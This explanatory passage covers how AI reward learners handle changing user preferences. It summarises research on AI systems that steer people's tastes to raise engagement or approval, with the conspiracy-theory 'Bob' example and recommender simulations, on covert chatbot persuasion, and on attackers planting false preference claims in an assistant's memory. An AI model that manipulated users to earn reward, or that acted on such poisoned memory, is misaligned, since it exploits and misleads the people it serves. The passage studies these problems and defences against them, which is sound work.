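A developer can test the question's wording by showing each version to a random half of users. If the leading version gets many more requests for long replies than the neutral one, the wording is producing some of the answers. The developer can then check which version better predicted users' choices over the following weeks, as long as the assistant keeps offering both short and long replies after the question.

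## Changes caused by the learner or by tampering, and whether to follow them

A user may sincerely say, in answer to a neutral question, that they now prefer long replies, but they may have come to like them only because the assistant kept writing them. It may also be that the user never changed their mind and someone else planted a claim in the assistant's stored notes. So even a learner that correctly detects a lasting change needs a rule for whether to adopt it.

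### Rewards that the AI can change

The standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends it to a dynamic-reward version. In this version, the person has a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

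In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which turns him back. In his ordinary state, Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at +100 and −100 respectively.

Suppose the system acts ten times, and Bob scores each action with the preferences he has at that moment. If the system always shows him conspiracy theories, he scores the first action −100 and the other nine +100, for a total of 800. If it leaves him alone, the total is 100. Converting Bob gives the higher total once the system plans at least three steps ahead. With his ordinary preferences, Bob would score those ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000.

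Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system could maximise:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What happens to the ordinary Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His current ones at each step | Converted, given three steps or more | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | His preferences at the end | Converted, even with one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
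| Initial | His preferences at the start | Left alone | Locks in whatever he started with |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the AI | Left alone | Can't aim for better preferences than those |
| Constrained real-time | His current ones, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | His current ones, one step ahead | Left alone | Less capable, and still rewards clickbait |
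| Privileged | A version that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | The designer has to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | All versions, none of which may do worse than without the AI | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

Recommender systems trained for long-term engagement come closest to the real-time objective. RLHF is closer to the final objective because annotators judge a reply after reading it. A reply therefore scores well if reading it persuades them to like it.

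Holding to the initial preferences is less safe than it sounds. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Holding to initial preferences can also change people. Another character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

Under most of the objectives in the table, the AI leaves Bob alone, which seems right. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI trainer considers nudging her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now but would be glad of it afterwards. The states, rewards and probabilities are identical to Bob's, so any objective that protects Bob also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her. The difference between the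 two cases must therefore lie in something other than the rewards and how they change.

Even with θ in the state and a single reward function, a designer still has to decide which version of the person scores each action. The difficulty lies in making that choice, since an ordinary decision process can represent the result. The analysis also assumes that developers know how a person's preferences respond to the AI, which none of them do.

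### Why a drift term does not help

In the local-level model, the term wₜ includes every change in preference, whatever caused it. Suppose two users start with no preference about reply length. By chance, the assistant starts by giving one user long replies and the other short ones, and it never switches. If each reply moves the user's taste by 0.02 towards the length of that reply, after 100 replies the first user is at +2 and the second at −2, and each picks the length they are used to 88% of the time.

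A filter with a gain of 0.095 tracks both users with a lag of only about 0.2. Its estimates are accurate, but neither user would have had the preference without the assistant. A random walk with q = 0.04 typically moves just as far in 100 steps, so the developer could attribute the whole change to drift. Raising q would only help the learner track the changes it causes more closely.

We can give the influence a term of its own:

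xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + b·aₜ + wₜ

Here aₜ is +1 for a long reply and −1 for a short one, and b is the effect of one reply on the user's taste. Ordinary logs give poor estimates of b because the assistant picks lengths to suit the user. Someone who was going to want longer replies anyway also receives more of them, which makes the estimate of b too large.

### Comparison groups and randomised exposure

Random assignment breaks this link. Suppose the assistant gives one of two randomly chosen groups only long replies and the other an even mix of long and short ones, whatever the users seem to want. Changes that would have happened anyway are equally likely in both groups, so the difference between the groups' averages is due to the replies.

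If everyone starts from the same preference, with q = 0.01 and r = 1, the variance of one answer after 100 replies is 2. An effect of 0.02 per reply adds up to a difference of 2 between the groups, which would be clear with 20 users in each. Detecting an effect a tenth as large would take about 400 users in each. Real users start from different preferences, which adds variance, but adjusting for an answer each user gave before the experiment removes much of it. If answers before and after correlate at 0.7, this adjustment roughly halves the number of users needed.

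The groups must answer the same questions at the end. Comparing the learner's estimates isn't enough, because exposure also gives the learner more data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a recommender that underestimates how much a user likes some category and so rarely shows it, which leaves the user few chances to correct the mistake. A temporary campaign that shows more of the category can then permanently raise the estimate, even though the user's taste hasn't changed.

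Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about users with cognitive biases. An observer who sees only a user's actions can do no better than guess whether the user is biased or is unbiased but in a different environment. If the bias depends on the user's beliefs, as confirmation bias does, the observer can tell these cases apart with a finite series of interventions.

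An experiment measures the assistant's average effect. If preferences shifted by an average of 0.5 among the assistant's users and 0.3 in the comparison group, the assistant accounts for 0.2 on average, but we still don't know which users would have changed without it. The result also depends on whether the comparison group gets no assistant, one that never adapts, or one that varies its replies at random.

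### Predicting influence before deployment

Experiments on users can measure a system's influence only after it has affected people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting the influence first. They train a model on records of what past recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model predicts each user's next preferences, so a developer can simulate how a new recommender would change users before releasing it.

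For the "natural" course of preferences, they use a recommender that shows items at random. They then score what users choose under a new recommender in three ways: by the preferences users have at the time, by those they started with, and by those they would have had with random items. The results come from simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
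|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, rewarded for all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users to tastes that were easier to satisfy, and its recommendations were worthless when judged by the users' original tastes. Rewarding all three scores reduced engagement by about 30% and prevented most of that damage. Training against the learned model of users worked nearly as well as training against the simulated users themselves.

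The scores in the bottom row are high partly because training targeted them. The researchers also built the simulation so that some tastes were easier to satisfy than others, which created an incentive for manipulation. The learned model overestimated the ordinary long-term recommender's combined score, giving 8.91 instead of 6.33, but it still ranked the two long-term systems correctly.

The random baseline is questionable too, because a random feed also influences users. In the simulation, random items moved users' tastes in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations.

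### How far AI moves opinion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a randomised experiment with 3,160 people, who first used a custom chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a random group used a version that argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

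Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote for a basic income of $1,500 a month, the shift would be about 1 percentage point from the covert argument and 21 from the open conversation.

The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Rarity is only part of the explanation, though. For people who received the argument because of their assignment, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068. The third of participants expected to give the chatbot the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views shifted no more. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

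The open conversation had one advantage because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times the covert effect.

Other studies find strong effects when people agree to a conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for charity. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no sign of comparable effects outside studies.

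The 1-point figure is limited reassurance for the developer of a reward learner, because a chatbot can bring up basic income only occasionally, but every reply exposes users to its style through length, tone and level of detail. No result here measures how much that constant exposure changes users' taste.

Small effects are also invisible in one user's record. If opinions on basic income drift as slowly as risk aversion did in the Dutch survey, a person's opinion typically moves by about 0.09 standard deviations in eight weeks without any chatbot, more than twice the covert effect. Averaging across a million users cancels this drift but preserves the effect of a push in one direction.

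### False records of a preference

An assistant with long-term memory reads documents, web pages and the output of other programs, any of which may contain a false claim about what the user wants. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a system that tries to distinguish a planted claim from a real change of mind, a preference that holds only in one setting, and a sarcastic or careless remark.

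When a new claim contradicts the record, CAPTURE can keep the old belief, add the new one, limit a belief to one setting, replace it, quarantine the claim or ask the user. It separately stores lasting values, setting-specific preferences and passing goals, and without fresh support its confidence in them halves in roughly 69, 7 and 1.4 days respectively. A quarantined claim can't affect replies, and the system drops it after 14 days if nothing corroborates it.

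Many simpler systems use only two clues: how long ago something last supported the old belief, and which channel the new claim came through. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule of this kind:

share of planted claims accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how much real and planted claims differ on those two clues, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker imitates real changes perfectly, δ is 0 and the rule does no better than a coin flip. In a matched set of 480 pairs, δ was about 0.335, so the two error rates had to add up to at least 66.5%. A filter that accepts claims only from the user's own channel accepted 20.8% of planted claims and rejected 45.6% of real changes, a total almost exactly at the limit. A separate classifier that used the whole history had error rates totaling 33%.

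Asking the user provides new information, so the limit doesn't apply. By their theorem, always asking beats every rule that never asks if the burden of the question, measured relative to the harm of a mistake, plus the error rate of the answer is below the best error rate without asking. For the two clues, with planted and real claims equally common, the best error rate without asking is half of 66.5%, or about 33%. If a question is a tenth as bad as a mistake and 5% of answers are wrong, the total is 15%, so asking is well worth it.

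The main test used 480 conversation histories from 96 simulated users:

| Method | Real changes followed | Harmless remarks mistaken for changes | Planted claims that affected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recent claims | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Trust only the user's channel | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Standard network, same training labels | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

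Most of the improvement over the simple rules seems to come from training on labelled examples, since the standard network did nearly as well as CAPTURE. CAPTURE's security advantage also disappeared against attackers who adapted to the system. They succeeded 24.7% of the time against CAPTURE and 22.1% against the channel filter, a difference that could be due to chance. But CAPTURE still followed more of the real changes.

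On *HorizonBench*, which has changing preferences but no planted claims, CAPTURE revised beliefs about as accurately as the rule of trusting recent claims (0.78 against 0.79). Hossain and colleagues also replayed the histories of 40 real users with planted claims added. CAPTURE kept most of its lead over the best simple method, but it got the answers to its questions from stored labels that were always right, while real users would sometimes answer wrongly.

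Asking the user works much better against planted claims than against influence. A user who never asked for short summaries can say so, but Bob, once converted, will sincerely say that he wants conspiracy theories.

### Which preferences to serve

People often change their minds for good reasons, and an assistant that held them to their old preferences would serve them poorly. For example, someone may doubt that they would like detailed answers, then read a few and find them useful. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that scrutiny. There is a strong case for following a change that came from reasons the user could examine, even if the assistant supplied them. The old preference doesn't deserve more weight just because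 it came first, since it may itself have come from advertising or habit.

The case for holding to earlier preferences is that later approval is weak evidence of a good change when the influence itself produces approval. Suppose 95% of people who changed their minds for good reasons endorse their new preference, and so do 90% of people whom a system manipulated. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that a person changed their mind for good reasons by only 1.06.

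People also make rules for their future selves. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, and then asks it for fast food. She had wanted help resisting this request. But if she asks a year later, after her health has improved, refusing seems more disrespectful than helpful.

A developer can test whether a change is reflective. The assistant can tell the user what it has been showing them, present the best case for the old preference, and ask again after a few weeks without the influence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and that later corrections reversed the effect. A preference that rests on such a belief should disappear once the belief is corrected, and by the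 definition used earlier, it never counted as a change in preference. Failing these tests is stronger evidence that a change wasn't reflective than passing them is that it was, because a manipulated preference can last too.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural but limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline. In the example of the two users, a total limit of 0.5 would prevent the assistant from continuing to give only long replies after the 25th. The limit protects people from large mistakes without requiring anyone to decide which changes are good. But it would also restrict a tutor whose student is learning to enjoy mathematics, and it is only as reliable as the estimate of the baseline.

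For reply length, it seems right to follow the user's current preference, as long as the assistant sometimes varies the length so that the user can return to the earlier preference. More caution makes sense when a mistake could do serious harm or be hard to reverse, as with health, money or a robot's safety precautions. In these cases, the learner should record the new preference but keep acting on the old one until the change has persisted after correction and over time. Developers should also avoid training the system on approval that the system itself caused. Scoring it by the preferences of a comparison group removes the direct reward for changing its users, though Derek's case shows that it can still change them as a side effect.

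Users can decide in advance how some changes in their preferences should be handled. For example, Alice could tell her assistant to lift her ban on fast food only if she asks on two different days.
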